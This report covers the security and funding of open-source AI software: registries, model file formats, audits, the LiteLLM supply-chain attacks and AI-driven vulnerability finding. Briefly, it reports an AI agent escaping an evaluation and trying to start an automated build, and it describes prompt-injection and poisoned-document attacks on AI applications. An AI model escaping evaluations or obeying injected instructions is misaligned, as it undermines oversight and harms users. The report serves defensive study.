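A grant to Log4j 1 would have had no obvious recipient, and its users already had two maintained replacements, Log4j 2 and logback. In such cases, the money would do more good paying engineers to help the most widely used projects that still depend on the old software switch to a replacement.

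## Where is AI software most exposed?

Ranking packages by use shows how many programs rely on each one, but not what an attacker could steal through it, which varies a great deal in AI software. Malicious code in a charting tool may reach only a researcher's laptop, while the same code in a gateway, a program that passes requests to AI models, can collect a company's access keys for every AI service it uses.

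### From compilers to agents

The AI supply chain is the code, model files, data, registries and build systems that people use to make and run AI systems. The table starts with the most general software and ends with agents, which use an AI model to carry out tasks, and the connectors that link agents to other programs.

| Layer | Examples | Who maintains it | Who pays | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
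| Ordinary foundations | Python, LLVM, curl | Foundations, company engineers, volunteers | Sponsors, grants, employers | A way into almost everything built on them |
| Numerical and training libraries | SciPy, scikit-learn, Transformers | Researchers, volunteers, companies such as Hugging Face | Public research money, donations, companies | Training data, and a chance to alter models before release |
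| Model file formats | pickle, safetensors, GGUF | The teams behind Python, Hugging Face's libraries and llama.cpp | Whoever funds those projects | Control of the computer that opens the file |
| Registries and model hubs | PyPI, npm, Hugging Face | The Python Software Foundation, GitHub, Hugging Face | Sponsors and grants for PyPI, companies for the others | The power to replace files that thousands of people download |
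| Serving software, which runs models | vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama | Company engineers, researchers, volunteers | Mostly companies that use or sell it | Users' questions, the answers, and costly processors |
| Agent frameworks and connectors | LangChain, LiteLLM, OpenClaw | Mostly young companies and their contributors | Mostly investors and customers | Keys to AI services, and anything the agent may read, send or delete |

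Grants to Python, curl and LLVM were protecting AI systems before funders described them that way. Some libraries higher in the software stack have also been well funded. Scikit-learn began as a Google Summer of Code project in 2007, and Inria, a French public research institute, has paid salaries on the project since 2010. In 2021 the French government announced a €32 million grant for it as part of a national AI strategy, according to Osborne. That is more than Germany's agency invested in about 60 projects in its first two years.

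Package registries have little money for the number of people they serve. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). AI has created a new way to exploit this lack of review. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these invented names, register malicious packages under them, and wait for a programmer to install one on a model's recommendation.

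Model hubs are attractive targets for the same reason. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which an AI agent escaped from an evaluation and gained limited permission to change source code. The agent tried to start an automated build but failed, and no public file changed. If it had succeeded, the compromise could have spread to everyone who downloaded the resulting build.

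Agents add a kind of dependency that ordinary software lacks. People extend them with "skills", which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats as third-party code that directly steers the system. A skill can mix code with instructions in plain English and works with the user's permissions, so reviewers have to read the English as suspiciously as the code.

### When opening a model runs a program

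A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Python programmers have often saved such lists with pickle, a built-in format for storing almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call other Python functions. An attacker can add a call that runs while the file is loading and gives them control of the computer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, malicious pickle files are often more reliable for attackers than hidden behaviour trained into a model, because the harmful part is ordinary code.

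Safer file formats store data without instructions. A safetensors file, for example, holds a short description of a model's numbers, such as their names and sizes, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that opens it only has to copy data, so an attacker can't use the format to call a function.

The program that reads a safe file format can still contain mistakes. Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, in *Security in the Wild*, found published flaws in llama.cpp and vLLM that let a malicious model file corrupt memory or run code. Three of the flaws they classified in serving software were out-of-bounds reads, the same kind of error as Heartbleed. A safe format therefore needs a well-tested reader, and fuzzing is a suitable way to test it.

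Model signing lets users detect whether someone swapped a model's files on a hub or in transit. The publisher computes a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it, and anyone who downloads the files can check that they match the fingerprint. A valid signature does not show that the publisher is honest, that the training data was clean, or that the publisher still controlled the build system at release. Signing also protects users only if the software that loads the model checks the signature.

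In late 2024, a review of 25 popular AI projects found none that checked signatures, fingerprints or records of origin for the data they downloaded.

### Twenty-five projects, four hours each

Alpha-Omega paid for the review, OSTIF supported it, and the security firm Ada Logics carried it out. Korczynski and Korczynski, of Ada Logics, say they chose projects for their popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to building or running AI. The projects ranged from chatgpt-web, with 1,900 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), to the agent AutoGPT, with 172,000. Eight of the 25 projects belonged to Hugging Face, so the results depend rather heavily on one company.

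The reviewers examined each project's practices and past vulnerabilities, then spent four hours reading its code. Unlike PHP's auditors, they did not agree on a scope with the maintainers first.

| What the reviewers looked for | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Active development | 21 |
| Any automated analysis of the code for security flaws | 6 |
| Such analysis on every change | 1 |
| Any fuzz tests | 2 |
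| A tool that proposes dependency updates | 11 |
| A published security policy | 9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Consistent review of all changes over long periods | 0 |

Some of these results look worse than they are. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. The reviewers also wanted two maintainers to approve every change, which is impossible for a project with only one. The review is good evidence that popular AI software lacked basic precautions, but not that it was worse than other young software, because the reviewers did not compare it with ordinary projects of similar age.

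The reviewers found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI, which fell into three kinds:

- **Prompt injection.** One application put markers around each message to show whether it came from a user or the system, but it did not remove such markers from what users typed. An attacker could end their own message early and write another that carried the system's authority.
- **Tainted data.** Two applications fetched data from elsewhere, for training or for a model to read, without checking that it was what they expected.
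- **Attacker-controlled hallucinations.** In an application for asking questions about documents, one malicious file could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other files.

The first two have fairly clear remedies. For the third, Korczynski and Korczynski could not point to a faulty line of code and knew of no mechanism that would prevent such attacks. A repair grant would not have fixed it, because someone first has to work out how to prevent them.

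Ten flaws in about 100 hours of reading is a high rate, but the reviewers were looking mainly for flaws of these kinds. All but one of the vulnerabilities the projects had already published were of traditional types. Thirteen projects had published at least one in the previous two years. The reviewers found no sign of earlier security work in the other 12, so those projects' clean records probably meant that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities.

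Fuzzing seems to have been the best use of the money. The reviewers added fuzz tests to one project written in a language that allows memory errors and connected them to OSS-Fuzz, which runs them continuously. The tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

Korczynski and Korczynski reported the flaws privately, but their account omits how the maintainers responded and how many flaws they fixed. It also doesn't show which flaws were found in which projects, which protected users at the time but prevents other funders from following up. OSTIF's usual audits at least count the fixes. A funder commissioning another quick review should ask for a second report six months later, with the number of fixes and the reasons for any refusals.

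The review also identified inexpensive tasks. Sixteen projects needed a page explaining how to report a vulnerability, and 14 could have switched on a tool to update their dependencies. Alpha-Omega and OSTIF have continued to work on software used in AI. Alpha-Omega says they have since brought in a specialist, Adolfo García Veytia, to improve how critical projects build and release their software.

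### Fifty published vulnerabilities

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues collected vulnerabilities that projects had published on GitHub up to June 2025. They started with 89 popular applications that depend on a language model and three frameworks for running models: llama.cpp, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker kit for Python. They found 50 vulnerabilities, 21 in applications and 29 in frameworks.

Only ten of the 89 applications appear in the results, so the other 79 had apparently published nothing. The 25-project review suggests that many had never set up a way to receive reports, though a few may have had nothing to publish.

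The flaws in the applications were mostly types also found on other websites. Six let an attacker make the server fetch data from an address the attacker chose, and five let an attacker plant a script in a page that other people open. The frameworks had lower-level problems. Ten of their flaws let an attacker crash or overload the program, and seven allowed remote code execution.

The researchers classed three application flaws as specific to language models because of the damage they did, such as exposing a key to an AI service. But each flaw came from an ordinary security mistake, in which the program failed to check who was making the request. Both studies suggest that most of the work of securing AI software needs good security engineers more than AI specialists.

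Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that vulnerabilities lasted an average of 234 days in applications and 504 in frameworks, and they contrast this with about 40 days for traditional open-source projects in an earlier study. Their averages are easy to misuse because they start from the first release that contained the flaw, not from the day somebody reported it. By that measure Heartbleed took about 750 days to fix, though OpenSSL released the repair six days after learning of the flaw.

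For 14 of the framework flaws, the advisory did not name the first faulty version, so the researchers assumed the flaw had been there since the project began. One framework flaw counts as lasting 2,340 days, longer than either llama.cpp or vLLM had existed. The median for applications was only 41 days. These numbers show that flaws can go unnoticed for a long time, but they are poor evidence that AI developers respond slowly.

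Four vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical, had no patch when the researchers checked. Fixing three of them would have required difficult changes to the software's design or performance. The maintainers of vLLM declined to fix the fourth because it affected only an unusual setup or a version no longer used by default. Their refusal resembles the dispute over PHP's settings file, and more money would not have settled either case.

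### How LiteLLM lost control of its releases twice

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. The company behind it also sells a business version. People install the free package 15 to 20 million times a week. Each gateway may hold keys to several AI services, so attackers have a lot to gain by compromising it. They published malicious versions in March 2026 and again in October.

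The March attack began in another project's security tool:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, and stole an access token.
2. On 19 March they used it to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on, as Akamai (2026) describes. Projects that used the add-on to scan their code then ran the attackers' code too.
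3. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. According to Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, it gave the scanner access to all its secrets, including the token for publishing on PyPI.
4. On 24 March the attackers used that token to publish two malicious versions, 13 minutes apart. The second could run whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM.
5. The malware gathered passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.
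6. About an hour later, researchers at the company FutureSearch noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. It kept starting copies of itself until their computer crashed, according to Integrity360 (2026).

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure of two hours and 32 minutes is more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and published the times of upload, first report and removal. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The number of victims was presumably smaller, because one company's build system may download a package many times a day.

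PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

LiteLLM made security changes that many security funders would have been willing to pay for. It replaced its credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and rebuilt its release system with a separate environment for each task. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which uses short-lived credentials instead of a stored token, and began signing its container images. LiteLLM says it also added Scorecard and planned signed records of how it built each release.

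Seven months later an attacker got around it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. On 27 May, a file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly and overwrote the file, but nobody revoked the key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter that system. Inside was a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation.
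3. The attacker used this token to collect others, including those of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch malicious code. The approval rules blocked the change until the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.
5. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.
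6. On 21 October LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malware.

The company froze LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI after an hour and 43 minutes, and removed the container images about an hour later. By then the malware could have copied AI companies' keys from the gateway's database and passwords saved in browsers, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026).

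Signing could not protect users from this attack, because the signature was valid. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the improvements it made after March did not prevent the October attack. In November it stopped signing releases with a stored key, so attackers have one fewer secret to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system could probably still obtain a valid signature. Revoking one exposed key in May would have been the measure most likely to stop the attack, and it would have cost almost nothing.

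Users also had a simple defence, a "cooldown" setting that makes Python's installers ignore any version less than, say, three days old. PyPI recommends this setting, which would have blocked both attacks as long as users made exceptions only for urgent security fixes. However, a cooldown works only if someone finds the malware during the wait. In March, the malware was found because a computer crashed at a company that had already installed it. If everyone waits, registries will need more people and tools to examine new releases.

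Attackers could access some gateways without malware. For *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Operators are partly responsible, but LiteLLM could prevent its software from starting with a default key.

### What GitHub's $10,000 buys

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund tries to teach such habits to many projects at once. Each project receives $6,000 during a three-week course, then $2,000 after a security check at six months and another $2,000 at 12 months. The first week covers the basics of open-source security, the second threat modelling and secure coding, and the third AI security and handling vulnerabilities. Maintainers can also ask GitHub's security staff for help throughout the year.

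$10,000 buys little of an engineer's time, so most of the value has to come from the training and advice. Holding back 40% of the grant is sensible because it gives maintainers a reason to keep up the work after the course ends.

GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports that the 67 projects in the third group, with 98 participating maintainers, shared $670,000. It calls the projects critical to AI, but GitHub's category for data science and AI contains only ten of them, including pandas and SciPy. Others, such as Python and LLVM, clearly matter to AI as well. The connection is less clear for Mastodon, a social network, and calibre, an e-book manager. A funder who wants to protect AI systems should check the list of projects before relying on that description.

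Most of the results describe work that people did rather than changes in users' safety. Except for the first row, the figures in the table cover all 138 projects in the first three groups.

| What GitHub counted | What a funder would still need to know |
|---|---|
| 99% of the 67 projects finished with GitHub's core security features switched on | Does anyone act on the warnings? |
| 191 new CVE numbers | How serious were the flaws, and how quickly did users get fixes? |
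| Over 500 code-scanning alerts fixed in six months | How many could an attacker have exploited? |
| Over 600 leaked secrets found and resolved | Did the owners revoke each one, or only delete it from view? |

Of the programme's results, the leaked secrets come closest to evidence that it prevented harm. There were more than four per project, and the October attack on LiteLLM shows the damage one can lead to. If the owners revoked them all, the programme probably prevented some break-ins.

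GitHub runs the fund, makes most of the tools it measures, and publishes the results, so it has an interest in favorable results. The projects also volunteered, which introduces selection bias. GitHub could check for this by comparing them at 12 months with similar applicants it turned away.

A fourth group of 50 projects received just over $500,000. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* lists 12 of them under AI, including LangChain, the model format ONNX and OpenClaw, which it calls the fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub. OpenClaw's team wrote a plan for responding to attacks and checked its automated workflows. Checking the workflows was a good choice, because the Trivy attack began in one of that kind. But GitHub's evidence for these achievements is mostly quotations from grateful maintainers.

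### Is the problem too little money or too much haste?

AI companies and their suppliers have plenty of money and good reasons to protect the software closest to their products. In March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Alpha-Omega's three main sponsors in committing $12.5 million, as the Linux Foundation announced. In July, Nvidia and other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to make tools for testing and controlling agents, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

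On this view, neglect is more likely in the shared libraries, registries and small build tools that AI software relies on and no AI company owns. Many of the packages selected for support using the 2026 model of PyPI have a single maintainer. The registry also depends on very few people. When attackers compromised LiteLLM in March, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, a charity, helped the company recover. Alpha-Omega's grants pay for both their jobs.

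Work on a registry also protects every package in it. In July 2026 PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Larson's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026). This stops an attacker with a stolen token from adding malware to an old release that people trust.

The attacks of 2026 support the opposing case, that fast-growing company projects are the weak ones. Companies own LiteLLM and Trivy, and the same attackers also compromised the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company. In May, another campaign hit more than 170 npm packages and the AI company Mistral's Python package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that campaign. Many of the 25 projects that Ada Logics reviewed had gained tens of thousands of stars within months, far faster than their maintainers had learned to handle vulnerabilities. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule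 so it could publish more often.

Attacks on these projects can also succeed quickly. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning enough trust to put a backdoor in XZ, whereas the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October published malware 11 days after first using the exposed key.

Known attacks are a biased sample, though. Malware that steals keys from thousands of computers soon attracts attention, while a patient attacker like Jia Tan may stay hidden in a small library. The 2026 record therefore probably understates the danger to little-noticed projects with few maintainers.

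Both sides can be right, because exposure and lack of money are different problems. Gateways and agents are probably the most exposed layer, since they hold credentials and their developers change them fastest. But a grant to a company like LiteLLM would add little to what the company would do anyway. It already employed a director of security in October, and it did not need a grant to revoke a key. Its business customers are also better placed than donors to demand safer releases. Private grants should do more good in the shared layers, where developers have no customers to satisfy or investors to call on.

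Some company projects will end up in that position too. Two of the 25 in the Ada Logics review were already entirely inactive and two more were partly so, despite their popularity. When a start-up closes or loses interest in its code, people may keep using it for years, as they did with Log4j 1, and there may be no owner left to pay for repairs.

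## What should money buy now that AI finds the bugs?

Repairs became the bottleneck in security work in 2026 because AI made finding faults so much faster. In late 2024, Ada Logics spent about 100 hours reading code to find ten AI-specific flaws in 25 projects. By June 2026, AI models could scan a major project and find vulnerabilities in minutes, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Paying for more scanning now does little good unless someone also checks the findings and writes and releases the fixes.

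### From bad reports to too many good ones

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities in it. In January 2026 he ended the payments for good because low-quality AI reports were flooding the project, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The reports then improved. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, dates the change to the spring, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic called this restricted programme Project Glasswing, and OpenAI followed with similar programmes.

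Valid reports caused a different problem. Many people were running the same tools on the same code, so they often reported the same bugs. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that duplicates had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". In August, OpenSSL's team said that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. At the end of November, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) described researchers using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale. Part of that growth comes from more projects opening a channel, so OpenSSL's figures are better evidence of the load on a single team.

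A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said it took 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting a repair, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. At that rate, 70 messages a month would take 35 to 70 hours, which would cost about $60,000 to $130,000 a year at OpenSSF's planning rate, excluding repairs. OpenSSL has had paid developers since 2014, but a volunteer with a day job cannot spare that much time.

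### What the AI companies gave

The companies that make the models have paid for part of the response. The $12.5 million of March 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business, which gave $2.5 million. Alpha-Omega, whose earlier grants had mostly paid for security staff, manages the money with OpenSSF. The full amount would pay about 42 engineers for a year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing, and said OpenSSF could help with triage.

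Through Glasswing, Anthropic also gave the Apache Software Foundation, the home of Log4j, a donation and access to its models. Apache's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that the foundation scanned 230 of its repositories in three days in August 2026.

Apache did much of the useful work before the scans began. Its security team asked projects to write threat models, using a tool contributed by Alpha-Omega. The committees that run 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories between them, each set out what their software trusts by design, what it leaves to its operators, and what is out of scope. The security team checked every threat model against the code. Scans that used a threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI did less work rediscovering decisions the project had already made. At PHP, maintainers and auditors disagreed about one such decision, how to treat attackers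 who could edit a settings file, after the audit.

Each finding came with a draft patch and a separate review of that patch. Apache sent sensitive findings privately to the affected projects and put the most urgent first. It judged urgency by how people run the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches could wait. Apache reports few false positives but has not said how many vulnerabilities the scans found or how many its projects have fixed. A funder should ask for both numbers before copying the programme.

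OpenAI's Patch the Planet, the programme under which Calif found the PHP flaws, pairs experts with the company's models. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes the results in a list called *Issues found*. Several entries concern vLLM. In one, a request can make a tiny image expand into huge blocks of data, which could let an attacker tie up expensive hardware with very little effort. The list gives each flaw's severity and shows whether someone has proposed a change to the code. Outsiders can check such a list far more easily than a total count of flaws, but a proposed change protects users only after the maintainers accept and release it.

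### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft tested how much checking AI findings need before they are worth a maintainer's time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

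A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in an official release.

The researchers spent about two days per project on these checks, according to 商傳媒. At OpenSSF's planning rate, the checking cost about $150 per report if one person worked those two days, or about $1,000 if all seven did. OSTIF's audits in 2025 cost about $12,000 per finding, though that money also paid for tests, threat models and checks on the repairs. The pilot's figures leave out computing, GitHub's staff and the maintainers' own work. Even so, checking looks cheap enough for a private funder to pay for a lot of it.

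The pilot probably shows the method at its best, because all six projects had already received money and training from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. Microsoft also announced a new version of its security model at the same time, which gave it a reason to present the results favorably.

Microsoft used the same scanning system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) records 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVE numbers from those reports. The researchers also built eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

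In both cases, developers fixed more than half of what they received. But the chief executive of Endor Labs, a security company, said in June that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated vulnerabilities found in recent months had patches. Some maintainers had had little time to respond, and Endor Labs sells products for this problem. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that careful checks and a proposed fix make a difference.

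### From report to fix at Akrites

Over about two months in mid-2026, companies and foundations announced at least five joint efforts to handle the surge in bugs found by AI. The US government announced its own programme, Gold Eagle, in July. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June, focuses most on getting fixes into the original projects.

Akrites has 19 founding organisations and seed money from Alpha-Omega. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, so the founders alone could supply 19 to 190 people. The emergency team that OpenSSF proposed in 2022, and apparently never built, would have had 30 to 40. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenSSF had dreamed of something like Akrites five years earlier but had not made it a priority.

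A report is meant to pass through these stages:

1. A member or an outside researcher submits a vulnerability together with a proposed patch.
2. Akrites' response team decides what to handle first, using lists of priorities that the members draw up.
3. Engineers confirm that the attack works and test the proposed fix.
4. They use an AI model to find duplicates. Robinson estimated that about 30% of the first few thousand reports were duplicates.
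5. They set a date for publication that follows the original project's own policy.
6. They contact the maintainers and submit the patch for review.
7. Once the maintainers have accepted the patch and the secrecy period is over, Akrites publishes the details.
8. Akrites measures the outcome and adjusts its automated tools.

Francis Perron, who directs the response team, said on a security mailing list that Akrites would by default confirm a flaw, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before telling the project. Perron (2026) added that the team would try to involve maintainers earlier where it could. Early contact matters most for difficult repairs. PHP's developers, for example, rejected fixes that would have broken existing programs, and an outsider could easily have written such a fix.

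The second stage also deserves a private funder's attention. If members set the priorities, a library that matters to schools or small charities but to no member could wait a long time.

Akrites' most disputed promise is to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages without an active maintainer. In a message quoted by Perez (2026), Eli Schwartz, a developer with the Linux distribution Gentoo, objected that the Linux Foundation was offering to take over people's projects instead of giving them the money they had lacked for 20 years. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the promise covers only projects with no active maintainer.

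That led another developer to ask how many weeks of silence would make a maintainer inactive. Kroah-Hartman guessed that an Alpha-Omega article on spotting abandoned dependencies might explain the method (Greg KH, 2026), but nobody in the exchange gave a number of weeks.

Shepherd (2026) raised the legal problem that an open-source licence may allow anyone to copy and change a program but not to use its name. Akrites could then publish a repaired copy under a new name, but people who had installed the original would not receive it automatically. This weakens the plan most for projects that are abandoned or retired but still in use, which are the ones it would help most. Robinson estimates that these make up 16–40% of open-source projects.

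### Who should get the fix first?

Two commercial efforts let some organisations use a fix before the public knows about the flaw. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in May 2026 with a $5 billion commitment. Chainguard announced Athena in June, less than two weeks before Akrites, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*.

| | Akrites | Lightwell | Athena |
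|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Linux Foundation | IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard |
| Who writes the fix | The reporter and engineers lent by members | Red Hat's engineers | Chainguard |
| Who can have it early | Software distributors, through existing channels | Customers of the top service | Coalition members |
| What the public gets | A fix in the original project | A fix coordinated with the original project | Disclosure to the original project, after members' protected versions are ready |

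Lightwell sells two services. Lightwell Network is a catalogue of more than 6,500 repaired packages, according to Red Hat. IBM offers it free to over 185 research universities and 100 large charities and think tanks. Clearinghouse Premier lets customers report a flaw that is still secret and ask for a fix to the exact version they run, according to SecurityBrief UK. IBM is offering this service first to preselected critical US infrastructure.

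JPMorganChase, a founding member of Akrites, makes the strongest case for early access. Attackers can use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out the flaw and build an attack almost at once. A bank or power company needs longer to test and install the update, so publishing a patch to everyone at the same time favours attackers. JPMorganChase's security chief therefore wants to measure success by how many systems have the patch rather than how quickly it comes out.

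A survey of 308 security practitioners gives some support to this view. Abby Kearns reports in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) that the most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). A fix made for the version a customer already runs reduces the risk of breakage. Kearns heads ActiveState, which sponsored the survey.

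The case against early access starts with secrecy. In its launch letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the group warns that every extra party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of 24 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking a given flaw. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

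Private fixes can also go wrong because the fixed software itself can reveal the flaw, even if nobody discloses it. Chainguard, which now leads a coalition built on private fixes, took that risk in October with its early release of PHP.

Charging for early access to fixes also raises a question of fairness. Mehran Farimani, chief executive of the security company RapidFort, argues that fixes should not sit behind "proprietary walls". RapidFort has its own products to sell, but the worry is reasonable because a business that charges for early protection gains if the public has to wait longer.

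The risk depends on who receives the early fix. A Lightwell customer who reports a flaw already knows about it, so giving that customer a private repair adds little risk. Sending a repaired version to two dozen Athena members adds much more risk. Linux distributors have also long received fixes in advance, but they use the time to prepare packages that they release to everyone at the same time. A funder could reasonably support early preparation on those terms, provided the original project gets the patch by a fixed date.

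Banks have also set up a way to share the cost of repairs. In June, the Fintech Open Source Foundation established the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, which pays vendors to maintain fixes for older versions for 12 or 24 months under contracts with set service levels. Its pilot repaired four important Java frameworks. The first releases went into a members-only repository, so the same question about access applies here.

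Few results have appeared since September. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Akrites would begin accepting AI-generated reports that month, but by early December Akrites did not seem to have published a count of fixes that maintainers had accepted. In October, *IBM's AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse finds hundreds of Java flaws* (Geller, 2026) covered Lightwell's progress. AI has made finding flaws easy, so finding hundreds of them is little evidence that Lightwell works.

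### What the big numbers count

The programmes' published totals measure different stages of the work, though they look comparable. Athena's first figures come from SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

| Programme | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Athena, late June | Over 20,000 | Findings "processed" |
| Athena, late June | Over 2,000 | Patches developed, for 500 projects |
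| Athena, early July | Over 40,000 | Vulnerabilities "processed", 42% of them critical or high |
| Akrites, after two months | Thousands | Reports received, including duplicates |
| Lightwell, at launch | Over 6,500 | Repaired packages in a catalogue |
| MDASH, Linux kernel | 38 | Fixes accepted by the kernel's developers |
| MDASH, six-project pilot | 14 | Fixes released to users |

Athena's total is nearly 3,000 times the number of fixes released in the GitHub pilot, but the pilot also began with thousands of raw findings. If GitHub and Microsoft had published only those findings, their programme would have looked much larger, and funders would have learned much less from it.

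Severity ratings don't solve the problem. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) warn in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that AI tools tend to exaggerate severity because they lack information about how people have set up the software. Chainguard's chief executive argues that ratings can also be too low, since an attacker may combine several minor flaws. Both are right, so a percentage of "critical or high" findings is hard to interpret without knowing who assigned the ratings.

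Funders could ask every programme for the same four numbers: how many separate flaws were confirmed, how many fixes the original project accepted, how many fixes were released, and what share of users installed them. The last is the hardest to collect, but Akrites has said it will judge itself by deployment.

### Proofs and rewrites

If AI can find and fix bugs, it may also be able to rule out whole classes of them. One way is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A second program, called a proof checker, confirms every step.

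For Heartbleed, the useful property would have been:

*For every message of up to N bytes, OpenSSL reads only memory that belongs to that message.*

A proof covers every message up to the chosen size, while tests try only some of them. This proof would have failed on the faulty version of OpenSSL, because a one-byte message with a false length broke the rule. That failure would have exposed the missing check.

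Such proofs used to be too expensive for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, which would cost $6 million at OpenSSF's planning rate. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic explained in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that the proof for one library shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

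A proof of memory safety would not have stopped Log4Shell or the October attack on LiteLLM. Log4Shell exploited a feature that worked as Log4j's developers had designed it, and the LiteLLM attack began with an exposed key. A change to the code can also make an old proof irrelevant, so a grant for proofs should cover rerunning them with each release.

A second approach is to rewrite old code in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors automatically. Prossimo already funds such rewrites, and AI models could speed up the first drafts.

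But a rewrite can introduce new logic errors, and the maintainers have to look after code they did not write. A funder who rewrites someone else's library still has to persuade its maintainers to adopt the new version, or find new maintainers and persuade users to switch.

### Will maintainers' time become less scarce?

People who work on these programmes disagree about how much AI can automate. Robinson says Akrites could take in tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, thinks open-source software could become safer than private software if AI fixes flaws as quickly as it finds them. A maintainer of Netty, one of the projects in GitHub's pilot, told its organisers that repairs still depend entirely on maintainers' limited time.

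OpenSSL's inbox shows how much automation would have to achieve. For the total workload to stay the same as messages rise from nine to 70 a month, the time spent on each must fall by

1 − 9/70 ≈ 87%

Suppose the team used to spend four hours on each message, from reading it to releasing any fix. It would now have only 31 minutes for each, roughly the shortest time that the ImageMagick maintainer needed just to understand a report. Filtering out duplicates helps, but not enough. If 30% of the 70 messages were duplicates, 49 would remain, and the time spent on each would still have to fall by 82% from the original four hours.

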